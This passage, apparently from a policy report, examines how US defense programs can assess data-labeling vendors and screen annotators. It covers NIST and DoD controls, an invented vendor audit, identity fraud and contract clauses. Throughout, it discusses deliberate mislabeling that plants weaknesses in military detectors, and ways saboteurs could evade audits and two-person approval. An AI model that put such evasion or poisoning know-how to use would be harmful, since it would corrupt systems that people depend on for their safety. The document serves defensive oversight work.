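However, SR-6(1), which covers testing, is listed only for infrastructure. A program that followed the lists exactly would review a labeling vendor's paperwork but test only its computer suppliers. That seems backwards, because paperwork is very little help in checking whether a vendor has labeled launchers correctly, though it may be good evidence about a manufacturer's servers. The guide doesn't explain the choice, but nothing in it prevents a program from adding SR-6(1) for the model.

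The guide describes an attacker who gets into the training environment and changes data or labels to plant a weakness that "may not be easily detectable". It adds that poisoned data can also arrive through the supply chain. Most of the protections it recommends, such as configuration control, identity checks and encryption, secure the training environment. They would stop an intruder but not an annotator whose job is to enter labels. The protection that applies to a dishonest vendor is due diligence when buying datasets, which the guide mentions in passing.

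The strictest provision requires DoD organizations to hold their suppliers to the same security standards as the organization that maintains and uses the AI system. The guide attributes this requirement to two older DoD instructions on protecting critical technology. Taken literally, the provision would require a subcontractor's office in Nairobi to meet the standards of the Army unit that uses the detector. The guide doesn't say how a labeling vendor could do that, or whether the rule covers an annotator working from home.

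Most of the document is advice, presented as tailoring guidance and best practices, and programs decide which of the listed controls are appropriate and feasible. It does not apply retroactively to systems already operating, although DoD asks organizations to use it in their annual reviews of those systems. A program that skips SR-6 for its labeling vendor has therefore not violated the guide. It may still have violated a binding requirement if SR-6 is in the CNSSI 1253 control set for its system, in which case it should have recorded the departure in its security plan.

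### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is preparing AI overlays, which add or adjust controls in its general catalog for one kind of system. The project began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. NIST renamed it *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* on October 20, 2026, because a September 29 executive order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The change did not affect documents the project had already issued.

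The most detailed of these is an annotated outline from January (NIST, 2026), which covers predictive AI, the category that best fits an object detector. Its two examples are a system that predicts when machines will need repair and one that screens job applicants. The outline assumes that an organization already has in place the moderate baseline, NIST's standard set of controls for systems where a breach would do serious but not severe harm. According to myctrl.tools, that baseline includes SR-6, so the outline assumes supplier assessments are already required and doesn't explain how to assess a labeling vendor.

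Some of the outline's proposals would help indirectly, including SR-4 on provenance and a control on using all-source intelligence in risk assessments. The outline also suggests that organizations could use quality metrics for a model to set acceptable levels of trust in its training data, and should not deploy a model that falls short. A buyer could use this to require a maximum error rate for each important class, though the outline gives no numbers.

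The list of controls is incomplete, and NIST asked readers to identify gaps, including any need for new controls. NIST had hoped to publish a draft for comment early in fiscal 2026, but in January it moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June. In early December the project's page still listed nothing newer than the January outline. A planned volume for AI developers might cover training data in more detail, but NIST does not expect to finish the series before 2027. DoD selects its controls through CNSSI 1253, so even a finished NIST overlay would not automatically bind a military program.

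### A worked assessment

An invented example shows what a program could do under the existing rules. The Army wants a detector that can find missile launchers in commercial satellite images. It is considering Larkfield, an Ohio vendor with 40 reviewers that sends most of the labeling to a subcontractor in Southeast Asia with 300 annotators. The full job will cover a million objects, and Larkfield has delivered a trial batch of 100,000.

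The assessors start with the purpose of the purchase. A detector that mistakes launchers for trucks could get soldiers killed, and NIST lists data that can affect life safety as a sign that a purchase is critical. The Army therefore works through all the risk factors. The table shows the most important ones.

| Factor | Question | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's ownership | Who can influence the company? | Shareholder register, board minutes | US founders hold 70% and a US fund holds 30%; no sign of foreign control |
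| Subcontractor's ownership | Who can influence the company? | Local company register | A holding company with unknown owners has 35% |
| Personnel | What do the companies know about annotators? | Hiring files, staff lists | The subcontractor checks only identity cards; four in five annotators leave within a year |
| Records | Can Larkfield trace a label to a person? | Account logs | The 300 annotators share 180 accounts |
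| Supply-chain oversight | How does Larkfield assess the subcontractor? | Past reviews | It sent one questionnaire two years ago |
| Quality | Are the labels correct? | Audit of 2,000 objects | 96% are correct, but the sample contains one launcher |

Each finding needs a confidence level. The assessors have high confidence in the account logs, which they examined themselves. They have moderate confidence in their finding on Larkfield's ownership, because they don't know who invested in the US fund. The quality figure is nearly useless for launchers, although it looks reassuring.

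The Army therefore uses SR-6(1) as well. During the trial, its analysts add 60 satellite images of launchers that the Army had parked on a test range. The subcontractor's annotators mislabel nine of them as trucks, an error rate of 15 percent. With so few images, the true rate could be from about 8 to 26 percent. Larkfield's own reviewers mislabel three of the same images.

The concentration of errors in a few accounts is more worrying than the error rate. Three accounts handled 12 of the 60 images but made seven of the nine errors. An even spread would have given them about two. Picking out the three worst accounts after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, but the Army has good reason to ask who was using them. Larkfield can't say, because several people share each account. The errors might come from new employees who had never seen a launcher, or from one person mislabeling launchers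 on purpose.

The assessors record the threat as indeterminate and choose level 2 as the closest fit. They aren't required to report a level 2 risk to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, but they decide to because other agencies may unknowingly use the same subcontractor.

The Army decides not to reject Larkfield outright, because Larkfield's own staff did well and most of the problems lie with the subcontractor. It first considers having the Ohio office handle all the launchers, but any that the subcontractor had labeled "truck" would never reach that office.

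The Army instead lets the subcontractor draw boxes around vehicles without naming them. Larkfield's reviewers then name everything that looks like a truck. If a tenth of the million objects look like trucks, and each costs 50 cents to review, this adds about $50,000. The reviewers also search images of known military sites from scratch, because the subcontractor could still leave out a box. Rechecking the roughly 10,000 trucks in the trial batch costs another $5,000.

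Larkfield must give each annotator a separate account before the main job starts. If it can't find out who owns the holding company within 60 days, it must replace the subcontractor. The Army will repeat the assessment in six months instead of a year.

This assessment would probably have prevented the failure it found, a concentration of wrong launcher labels that nobody could trace. It would be much less effective against a manager at Larkfield who altered finished labels, because the company supplied most of the documents and the manager would have known about the audit. The test images helped because the Army had chosen them and kept them secret. After the change, the reviewers in Ohio have the most power over the launcher labels, so the next round of secret tests should concentrate on those reviewers.

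### Crowds, old datasets and new owners

SR-6 works best when the supplier is a company with a stable staff and a contract. Some sources of labels have neither.

When an open crowd does the labeling, the platform is the supplier, and a buyer can assess how it verifies identities, assigns tasks and detects duplicate accounts. Any assessment of the crowd itself soon goes out of date. If half the members leave every three months, only about 6 percent of the people working at one annual review will still be there at the next, so the review covers the platform's rules but gives almost no information about the workers. Assessing the rules may be enough for harmless classes such as roads, where the platform can assign tasks at random and combine several votes, but it isn't enough for launchers, because a buyer who found false labels could not trace them to anyone it could question.

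Crowd work also conflicts with SR-4(1), an addition to the provenance control that asks organizations to keep a unique identification for selected people in the supply chain. NIST says the identification should be good enough to support an investigation. An account name and a payment address might satisfy the wording, but a determined person can fake both.

A public dataset that anonymous workers labeled ten years ago is even harder to assess. The research group that published it may have dissolved, and nobody is under contract to answer questions. The assessor would have to record that no information on FOCI exists, which NIST allows. The buyer can learn more by examining the labels. Its own experts can audit the important classes, and published studies may already have measured the errors, as Penquitt and colleagues did for COCO and KITTI.

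The age of such a dataset makes a targeted attack unlikely, because an annotator a decade ago could hardly have known that a military program would use the labels. The labels in a published version also don't change, so once the buyer has audited that version and recorded its hash, an annual review adds little unless the publisher issues another. But an adversary can download the same files and study the labeling errors at leisure.

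The third difficulty is that a supplier's ownership can change between reviews. In June 2025 Meta invested $14 billion in Scale AI for a 49 percent stake. Hovde reports that many people in the industry saw this as close to an acquisition. Until shortly before, Scale AI had been a major partner of Meta's competitors OpenAI, xAI and Google, and some customers began to question its neutrality and look for other vendors. At the time, Scale AI held the bridge contract for Maven's labels.

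Meta is an American company, so its stake is not a FOCI problem by itself. A military buyer would still want to know whether Meta could see government data or labeling guides, whether it could appoint directors, and whether Scale AI would keep its best staff on government work. No public evidence suggests that the investment affected any military labels. But a program that had finished its annual review in May 2025 could have waited until the next review, 11 months after the investment, to ask about it.

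If changes of ownership happen at random times, an annual review detects them six months late on average. NIST recommends procedures for handling changes during a contract, and suggests monitoring company announcements and messages from suppliers. This would have worked for the Meta deal, which was front-page news, but would work poorly for a small foreign subcontractor whose owner sells a third of the shares privately. The contract should require suppliers to notify the buyer of ownership changes, because this is more reliable than searching the news.

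Fixed thresholds can mislead here too. US sanctions rules automatically bar dealings with a company if sanctioned persons own at least 50 percent of it. A vendor in which they owned 49 percent would fall outside that rule, but it would be very unlikely to pass an assessment for foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI).

### Screening foreign investors

A vendor assessment covers only one company. Hovde proposes using the government's broader powers over foreign investment and trade to monitor the whole labeling industry. The paper addresses the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. It focuses mainly on commercial AI, but its proposals also cover data for national security.

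The most specific proposal, from Hovde, would require foreign investors in US labeling companies to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency committee led by the Treasury that can investigate foreign investments and impose conditions on them. Investors must already notify CFIUS of some deals in advance, but for many others notification is voluntary. Covering all labeling companies would require a rule change, but Hovde thinks new guidance under the existing definitions would probably be enough to cover those whose data trains models for national security or critical infrastructure.

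CFIUS would consider how sensitive the vendor's datasets are, whether it works with developers of advanced or military models, and whether the investor has ties to a rival country. It would also compare each deal with others in the industry, because a small investment in a company that labels satellite images might look harmless until officials noticed that investors from the same country had bought into four of its competitors.

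This would help with the ownership of US vendors, but it would leave large gaps. Meta's purchase would not have needed a filing, because Meta isn't foreign. Neither would Larkfield's contract with its subcontractor, because hiring a foreign company is not an investment in an American one. For foreign vendors, Hovde turns to another Commerce Department power, over transactions in information and communications technology and services (ICTS). BIS could use it to stop American AI companies from buying labels from a vendor under a rival's control, especially labels for AI used in industry, infrastructure or national security.

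Hovde doesn't want a general ban on foreign vendors. American developers need data from many places, and a ban could leave gaps in their models' coverage of some regions and subjects. Indian companies are growing quickly, and Hovde would rather have them depend on American customers than on Chinese ones. As a major customer, the United States could press them to improve security and keep sensitive data from the Chinese government. Hovde's main condition is that no foreign supplier becomes the only source of an important kind of data.

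For military buyers, this argument is stronger for language data than for images. A program that needs Somali transcripts may have to look abroad, as Appen did, because few cleared Americans speak Somali. American analysts can label satellite images of launchers, so a foreign vendor mainly offers a lower price. The argument about influence also assumes that the vendor knows who its important customers are. A military buyer can't put much pressure on a vendor if it hides its identity behind intermediaries.

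All these proposals depend on officials knowing who owns the labeling companies. Hovde says that BIS, the Treasury and other agencies still need to identify the industry's important companies, investors and partnerships. BIS has no authority over much of what American labeling companies do abroad, including joint ventures and offices that serve the Chinese market. Hovde suggests that BIS get to know the companies, teach them about export controls, and consider whether to restrict sales of their more sophisticated software.

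NIST tells agencies to assess their most critical suppliers first, noting that the law behind these assessments recognizes that agencies have limited resources. An agency can pay an outside firm to research a vendor, but government officials have to set the priorities, judge the impact and decide what to do. NIST expects most of the information to be available from open sources, although assessors may find nothing on some factors. That is most likely for small private companies abroad, which are also the ones the buyer knows least about.

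The work of reviewing suppliers grows quickly with the number of subcontractors. If a vendor has four subcontractors and each has three of its own, the buyer has 17 companies to review. At 40 hours per review, reviewing them all every year would take 680 hours, or about a third of one person's working time, for a single labeling contract. An agency with 30 such contracts would need about ten full-time reviewers, some of them able to read foreign company registers. A vendor that does all its labeling with its own staff, as Enabled Intelligence did in late 2025, spares the buyer most of this work.

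## Screening the people who label

A supplier assessment covers the labeling company. Two other controls in NIST's catalog, PS-3 (personnel screening) and PS-7 (staff of outside providers), cover the people who work there. Screening can show who annotators are and how they have behaved, but not whether they label accurately or will stay loyal. Under US rules, the amount of screening depends mainly on how secret the data are, and much less on how much harm a false label could do.

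### What PS-3 and PS-7 require

PS-3 requires an organization to screen people before giving them access to a system and to rescreen them under conditions the organization sets. NIST mentions background investigations and agency checks as examples but sets no minimum. A related control, PS-2, requires the organization to rate the risk of each position and decide what screening it needs.

PS-3 also has four optional additions. PS-3(1) requires a clearance that covers the most highly classified information a person can access on the system. PS-3(2) adds a formal briefing for certain kinds of classified information, such as sensitive compartmented information. PS-3(3) applies to information that needs special protection, including CUI. It limits access to people whose official duties justify it and who meet any extra criteria the organization has chosen. PS-3(4) lets the organization set citizenship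 requirements.

PS-7 applies when the labelers work for an outside provider. The buyer must write down security requirements for the provider's staff, make the provider follow them, and monitor whether it does. The provider must also tell the buyer when someone who holds the buyer's credentials, badges or system privileges changes jobs or leaves.

PS-3 concerns access to a system, so the Army has to screen annotators who log in to an Army network. But if annotators work on the vendor's platform and the Army receives only a file of finished labels, a program office could argue that they never had access to an Army system. PS-7 would still require the Army to set rules for them, but the vendor would not have to report their departures, because they hold no Army credentials or privileges.

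### PS-7 and the tailoring guide

DoD's tailoring guide recommends controls in four tables, covering the design, development, use and monitoring of AI systems. PS-3 (personnel screening) and PS-5 (personnel transfer) appear in the development table, where they apply to AI models and not to the infrastructure that hosts them. PS-5 requires a review of people's access when they change jobs, for instance when an annotator becomes an auditor. The other three tables contain no personnel controls, and none of the four includes PS-7, which covers contractors and other external personnel.

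This does not excuse a program from PS-7. The guide describes its tables as a starting point, and it adapts the CNSSI 1253 control set without replacing it. PS-3 and PS-7 are both in NIST's standard sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, according to csf.tools' *PS-3* and myctrl.tools' *PS-7 External Personnel Security*. A military system's full control set therefore very probably includes them too. A program that dropped PS-7 would have to record the omission in its security plan. NIST's unfinished AI overlay also proposes no personnel controls, but it assumes the moderate set is already in place.

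A busy program office that uses the tables as a checklist might screen its own data scientists and ask nothing about the vendor's annotators, who probably outnumber them. PS-7 is the more important of the two controls when a vendor supplies the labels.

### Requirements for each kind of data

The table gives the usual requirements. A contract can add to them.

| Data | What the company needs | What annotators need | Can foreign citizens do the work? |
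|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | A facility clearance and approved rooms | A clearance at the level of the data | Almost never |
| Export-controlled | A license before it shares the data with foreign persons | Proof of US-person status, or cover under a license | Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum can; others usually need a license |
| CUI | Security that meets SP 800-171 | Some screening and a lawful government purpose | Often, unless a marking or contract forbids it |
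| Public images | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Yes |

A facility clearance is the government's decision that a company may handle classified information. The government considers foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) before granting one, so suppliers for classified work undergo some assessment.

The main export rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, cover technical data about military equipment. A photograph of a truck would not normally count, but images or a labeling guide that revealed how well an American sensor works might. Showing such data to a foreign person is legally an export, even inside the United States. Eligibility under the rules depends on a person's legal status rather than past conduct, so a permanent resident with several fraud convictions would qualify for access.

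SP 800-171 requires contractors to screen people before giving them access to CUI but doesn't specify how. One vendor might search criminal records, while another might only check an identity card.

DoD has more specific rules for cloud systems, which it sorts by impact level. In its guide, level 2 corresponds to public information and level 4 to nonpublic information such as CUI. From level 4 upward, administrators must be US citizens, nationals or other US persons, according to myctrl.tools' *PS-3(4) Personnel Screening*. Ordinary users can be foreign if DoD policy allows it and the authorizing official approves. An annotator would normally be an ordinary user, so someone who labels launchers may face a looser rule than someone who maintains the server. Level 2 has no citizenship rule of this kind. FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)* requires cloud providers to document any nationality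 requirements for each type of account, or to state that there are none, so a buyer can check.

### Public images in fielded models

Most of these rules exist to protect secrets, but a false label can do harm without revealing any. It can do as much harm on a public image as on a classified one.

Suppose the Army buys commercial satellite images, an overseas subcontractor labels the launchers in them, and engineers train a detector on the result. The Army then moves the detector to a classified network, where everyone who handles it needs a clearance, although the people who labeled the images did not need one. Restricting access to the finished detector would not remove anything it had learned from false labels.

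Programs could screen labelers more carefully under existing controls. NIST says that a position's risk rating should reflect how much damage misconduct could do, including to national security. A program could therefore give "launcher reviewer" a high rating even though the images are public, and use PS-7 to make the vendor screen whoever holds the job. In its guide, DoD also tells programs to consider the risks of combining information. A million public images labeled according to a military guide might need protection even if no single image does.

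The people to screen first are those who write the labeling guide or can alter finished work. Investigating everyone who labels roads and rooftops would be wasteful. In the earlier invented example, Larkfield had 40 reviewers and its subcontractor had 300 annotators, so starting with the reviewers would have required far fewer checks.

### Borrowed identities

A background check covers the person named on the form, who may not be the person doing the work. In October 2026 John Allen Kurrle Jr., a defense contractor employee with a Top Secret clearance, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He had let members of a North Korean remote-work scheme apply for jobs under his name and clearance. The scheme places workers with American companies, often under false identities, and sends much of their pay to the North Korean government.

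Between June and October 2025, the applicants received nine job offers, with salaries of $120,000 to $190,000, from at least 88 applications. One job was on a generative AI project for part of the US military, according to *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026). The employer, a California company, sent a laptop to Kurrle's home in Virginia, where the conspirators could control it from abroad. During a video call to verify job eligibility, the company noticed that the new employee did not match Kurrle's age or appearance. It had paid almost $2,200 for 32 hours of onboarding, but it dismissed the employee before any work on the military contract began. Kurrle claims not to have known of the North Korean connection at the time.

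The clearance was genuine, so checking government records would not have exposed the fraud. A video call did, but this check is becoming less reliable because software can now change a person's face during a live call. This kind of fraud also depends on remote work, which leaves unclassified labeling from home vulnerable. People who label classified images have to work in a secure room, where colleagues would notice a stranger.

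Other cases show that the problem extends beyond one contractor. Otto (2026) reported in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* that an operation using stolen identities had taken $3 million from 70 American employers. The Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* describes an American who obtained remote software jobs, including work for government agencies, on behalf of people in China. SecurityWeek reported on three Americans, one of them an active-duty soldier, who lent their identities to remote workers and helped them pass employers' screening, including drug tests.

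These cases concern pay, and none of the reports describes sabotage or false labels. But the cases show that people working for a hostile government can get hired under an American name, which is the hardest step for a foreign saboteur.

### Rented accounts on labeling platforms

On commercial labeling platforms, people buy and rent accounts that have already passed an identity check, mainly because platforms pay according to where a worker lives. An account registered in Canada or Spain can earn much more than one in Kenya, so the registered owner lets someone abroad do the tasks and they split the pay.

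Reporters for the European watchdog group AlgorithmWatch investigated this trade in *Scams and Shadow Workers*. Most of the offers they found were for Outlier, a Scale AI platform for training language models. Posing as a Spanish resident, they met a broker with a Kenyan phone number who began opening an Outlier account in the resident's name. The broker used a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from a home in another country. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. The broker claimed to get ten such accounts a day ready for work.

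The reporters then advertised their own account, offering 40 percent of its earnings to whoever did the work. Several people in Kenya were interested, and one said an account owner in Canada already paid 50 percent.

The sellers' claims are not very reliable. One took $100 from the reporters for an account and never delivered it. But the trade is clearly large. Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a *Business Insider* investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI-training accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content.

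Platforms do block some suspicious accounts. A Kenyan who claimed to manage a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of the team's accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. It did not directly say whether it could be certain that the person who signed up was the one doing the tasks.

AlgorithmWatch names the US Army among Scale AI's customers but reports no military tasks on rented accounts. If a military vendor used a platform with rented accounts, the records could list an account holder in Madrid who had never seen the images. Renting would also make voting among labelers less reliable, because one person could cast several votes on the same item.

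### Loyalty after the background check

People can also change after they pass a background check. Abraham Teklu Lemma worked as an information technology contractor for the State and Justice departments and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites. In November 2026 Lemma pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit espionage for Ethiopia, according to the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026). That August a former information technology specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency had pleaded guilty to transmitting national defense information. Judging by the headline of McClallen's *Ex-Defense Intelligence Agency Insider Threat Officer Pleads Guilty to Espionage* (2026), the specialist's job was to guard against insiders.

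Both cases involved secrets rather than sabotage. They are also weak evidence of how often screening fails, because the people it keeps out or deters rarely make the news.

The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every several years. It is now replacing this with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and send an alert when something needs review. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most clearances, stopped requesting periodic reinvestigations in June 2026, according to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). About 948,000 contractor employees are enrolled in continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of the total.

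Contractors complain about slow and opaque reviews. In September 2026 LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, told a government advisory committee that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs or programs. Coleman asked DCSA to publish expected processing times and to involve companies' security officers in resolving alerts. A DCSA official said the agency was gathering more information on how it handles alerts, and that some of the people who trigger them are hard to reach.

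The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and took 13 days on average to review them. It rated 92 percent low-risk and 2 percent, or about 10,000, high-risk. DCSA's waiting times may be quite different, but even two weeks per alert could leave trained annotators idle at a labeling vendor that has just won a large contract.

Continuous vetting can detect an arrest or a sudden debt. It is unlikely to detect that an annotator has come to oppose a war and begun mislabeling launchers, because a change of mind leaves no court or bank record. It also covers only people the government has enrolled, so it would miss most annotators of public images.

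### Measures that need no background check

A vendor can also limit what any one annotator can do, screened or not. The simplest way is to assign images at random. As shown earlier, two conspirators among 250 annotators would rarely be assigned the same launcher image when three people vote on each image.

Random assignment works less well when rare objects are close together. Suppose all 500 launchers are in ten large images, with 50 in each, and one annotator labels each image. A lone saboteur among 250 annotators has about a 4 percent chance of being assigned any of these images, but could then mislabel 50 launchers. The vendor can reduce this risk by cutting the images into pieces and sending the pieces to different annotators.

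The vendor can also cap how many examples of a sensitive class each person labels. If nobody handles more than five of the 500 launchers, mislabeling 200 of them takes at least 40 people. The vendor won't know in advance where every launcher is, but it can apply the cap to images of known military sites. But an annotator who sees only five launchers never becomes good at recognizing them. A specialist would make fewer honest mistakes but have far more opportunity for sabotage. As a compromise, the vendor could have specialists label the launchers and a second specialist, chosen at random, check each answer.

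Two-person approval is more useful against managers, whom random assignment doesn't restrain. DoD's guide lists it for both models and infrastructure, as dual authorization for changes (CM-5(4)). A vendor could require a second person to approve every edit to a finished label and every change to the labeling guide.

The second person may approve most changes without looking. If the approver properly examines only 5 percent of them, a manager who alters 200 labels one at a time will still almost certainly be caught, by the same arithmetic as for gold items. But a manager who adds one false rule to the labeling guide, or gets all 200 labels approved as a single batch, has a 95 percent chance of escaping notice. The approver should carefully read every change to the guide, because such changes are few and can affect thousands of labels.

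The guide also lists AU-10, non-repudiation, which means keeping records good enough that people cannot credibly deny what they did. If an audit finds one false launcher label, the buyer can use these records to find and recheck everything else that person labeled. The records can name the wrong person if annotators share or rent accounts, so the vendor still needs to confirm who is using each account, ideally at unpredictable times as well as at sign-up. These identity checks don't require investigating anyone's past.

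These measures also limit damage from careless annotators and from people who become disloyal after hiring, neither of whom a background check would stop. The measures can't keep someone from copying the images, so a buyer worried about leaks needs screening more than one worried only about false labels.

### Costs and fairness

Clearances shrink the pool of annotators, which can make splitting work among them less effective. With 20 cleared annotators and three votes per image, two conspirators would control about eight of the 500 launchers on average. With 250 annotators, they would have about a 5 percent chance of controlling any. A small cleared team is safer only if screening makes conspirators much rarer. Screening probably makes spies and criminals rarer, but nobody has published evidence that it reduces false labels.

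Low pay makes the shortage worse. The Scale AI job in St. Louis paid at most about $50,000 a year, while the jobs offered in Kurrle's name paid more than twice that. Those jobs probably required more skill, but they suggest that cleared people with technical ability have better options than labeling. That would lead to high turnover, and so to more new annotators who make honest mistakes.

In June 2026 DCSA said that AI was cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official said the aim was for AI to make many tiny decisions and then bring them to a human. If the claim holds for whole investigations, vendors could hire cleared staff more quickly, but faster checks would not increase the number of cleared Somali speakers.

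Organizations can't easily let uncleared people label classified data under supervision. NIST allows uncleared repair staff to work on a classified system if a cleared escort watches them and the organization keeps the data out of their sight, but an annotator has to see an image to label it.

Nationality limits are harder to justify than clearances for secret data. They exclude many people who would do the work honestly, and cases such as Kurrle's show that citizenship doesn't prove someone is trustworthy. They also raise the price of an American identity, which encourages the trade in borrowed ones. US employment law generally forbids companies to prefer citizens over permanent residents and refugees unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A vendor that advertises export-controlled work for "citizens only" may therefore be breaking employment law while trying to comply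 with export controls.

The best argument for such limits is that a hostile government can threaten an annotator who lives within its reach, or the annotator's family, and American investigators may be unable to check that person's past. But the risk of coercion depends more on where people and their relatives live than on which passport they hold. For public images, a vendor could consider this when deciding who may label launchers or edit the labeling guide, and leave the rest of the work open to everyone.

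## Contract clauses for labeling work

Supplier assessments, screening and audits all need the vendor's cooperation, which a buyer can insist on only if the contract requires it. The standard clauses in US defense contracts mainly protect information from theft and disclosure. Few of them deal with the accuracy of labels, so a program that wants more protection against false labels has to write its own terms.

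### The standard clauses and their new numbers

The standard clauses come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and its defense supplement, the DFARS, both of which the government is overhauling. Since February 1, 2026, defense contracting officers have used temporary replacement texts called class deviations, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*. The rules on information security and supply chains are now in DFARS Part 240, but most of the clauses kept their numbers. JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* lists two that changed. The clause on government security assessments went from 252.204-7020 to 252.240-7997, and the FAR's basic safeguarding clause went from 52.204-21 to 52.240-93.

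The table draws mostly on the July 2026 text in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), which a third revision replaced in September. Kiteworks, which sells compliance software, reports in *CMMC Phase 2 Pause* that the duties to safeguard information and allow government assessments stayed the same.

| Clause | What the vendor must do | Does it bind subcontractors? | Does it cover a false label? |
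|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarding (252.204-7012) | Protect its systems and report incidents within 72 hours | If they handle covered defense information | Arguably, if the vendor finds that it was deliberate |
| CMMC (252.204-7021) | Hold the required cybersecurity level | If they handle CUI or other nonpublic contract information | No |
| Assessments (252.240-7997) | Let government staff examine its security | Yes, except for off-the-shelf products | No |
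| Supply-chain risk (252.239-7018) | Mitigate the risk of sabotage | No | If an adversary was behind it |
| Inspection (FAR Part 46) | Deliver work that meets the contract, or redo it | No, but the vendor answers for their work | If the contract defines a correct label |

### Safeguarding information and reporting incidents

The safeguarding clause applies to "covered defense information", which is CUI or technical information with a military use that the vendor receives from DoD or produces for it. DoD's examples of technical information include data sets, so a labeling guide or a set of launcher labels could qualify even if the images are public. The program office has to identify this information in the work statement, and it may leave out the labels if it considers only the images.

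A vendor that holds covered information must meet the security standard SP 800-171. If it discovers a cyber incident, it must preserve copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give DoD access for a forensic investigation on request. It must also put the same clause in any subcontract that involves covered information. However, the vendor decides whether the information it passes on still needs protection, consulting the contracting officer "if necessary". A vendor that cut satellite images into small tiles might decide that the tiles no longer needed protection, and the subcontractor would then have no duty under this clause to report anything.

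Deliberate mislabeling might count as a cyber incident, which DoD defines as actions through computer networks that compromise or harm a system or the information in it. A compromise can be an unauthorized modification, so entering false labels in an online tool arguably qualifies. But the vendor would first have to realize that the mislabeling was deliberate, and its usual response to bad work is to dismiss the annotator and replace the labels. A program could remove the doubt by stating in the contract that suspected deliberate mislabeling is a reportable incident.

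Another clause, 252.204-7000, forbids a vendor to release unclassified information about the contract outside its own organization without written approval, and requires the vendor to put a similar rule in every subcontract. A buyer could use this clause against a vendor that posted military images on an open crowd platform, although the vendor might reply that the crowd workers were its subcontractors. The clause protects only secrecy, so it would not stop a worker from mislabeling the images.

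### Cybersecurity certification

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is DoD's system for checking that contractors protect information as they have promised. Level 1 covers basic protections, and level 2 the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Level 3 is stricter, and government assessors check it. A vendor that labels public images may still need level 1, because the program applies to nonpublic information "provided by or generated for the Government", and the labels are generated for the government. Before hiring a subcontractor to handle such information, the vendor must make sure the subcontractor also has the right level.

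Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, reported in July that DoD had paused the next phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program, which would have required third-party certification starting in November. Self-assessments would continue. DoD then received more than 1,100 responses from industry, over half of them in favor of the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Critics said the cost of certification fell too heavily on small companies, and many labeling subcontractors are small. By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Until November 2028, each program office decides whether its contract requires a CMMC level.

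The government can still send its own assessors, and the Defense Contract Management Agency's findings override the vendor's score. A vendor that misreports its score also risks a case under the False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for government payment. Kiteworks puts the civil penalty at $14,308 to $28,619 per claim.

SP 800-171 requires a company to trace actions on its systems to individual users, which would help against false labels. The subcontractor in the earlier Larkfield example, whose 300 annotators shared 180 accounts, would not meet this requirement. But a vendor could meet all 110 of the standard's requirements and still deliver a dataset that labels every missile launcher as a "truck".

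### Supply-chain risk and inspection

The supply-chain-risk clause comes closest to describing the threat. It covers information technology for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. DoD defines supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage such a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it. A backdoor planted through false labels fits that definition well.

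A single sentence in this clause sets out the vendor's duty, which is to mitigate supply-chain risk in what it provides. The clause sets no standard for doing so and does not require the vendor to report anything or pass the clause on to subcontractors. A vendor could also argue that the clause does not cover labels because they are not information technology, although the definition of that term includes services. If 200 launchers were found to be mislabeled, DoD would struggle to prove a breach, because a vendor that had used gold items and background checks could say it had mitigated the risk.

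The inspection clauses are more useful. The Department of Defense has applied revised quality rules since February 2026 under its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*. The long-standing clause for fixed-price services requires the vendor to keep an inspection system that the government finds acceptable. The government may inspect the work, including at a subcontractor's premises, and can make the vendor redo faulty work at no extra charge. It doesn't have to prove sabotage or any other cause to do so.

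These rights depend on what the contract promises. If it promises only "high-quality annotations", the parties can argue for months about whether a blurred launcher labeled "truck" is a defect. Under the usual clause for supplies, which might cover a finished dataset, accepting a delivery ends most of the buyer's rights except for fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or latent defects, meaning faults that a reasonable inspection would not have found. By the earlier estimate, experts could check every object labeled "truck" in a million-object dataset for about $50,000. A vendor could argue that a reasonable buyer would have done this and found the 200 false labels. If that argument succeeded, a buyer that skipped the check would have no remedy.

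### Excluding a supplier

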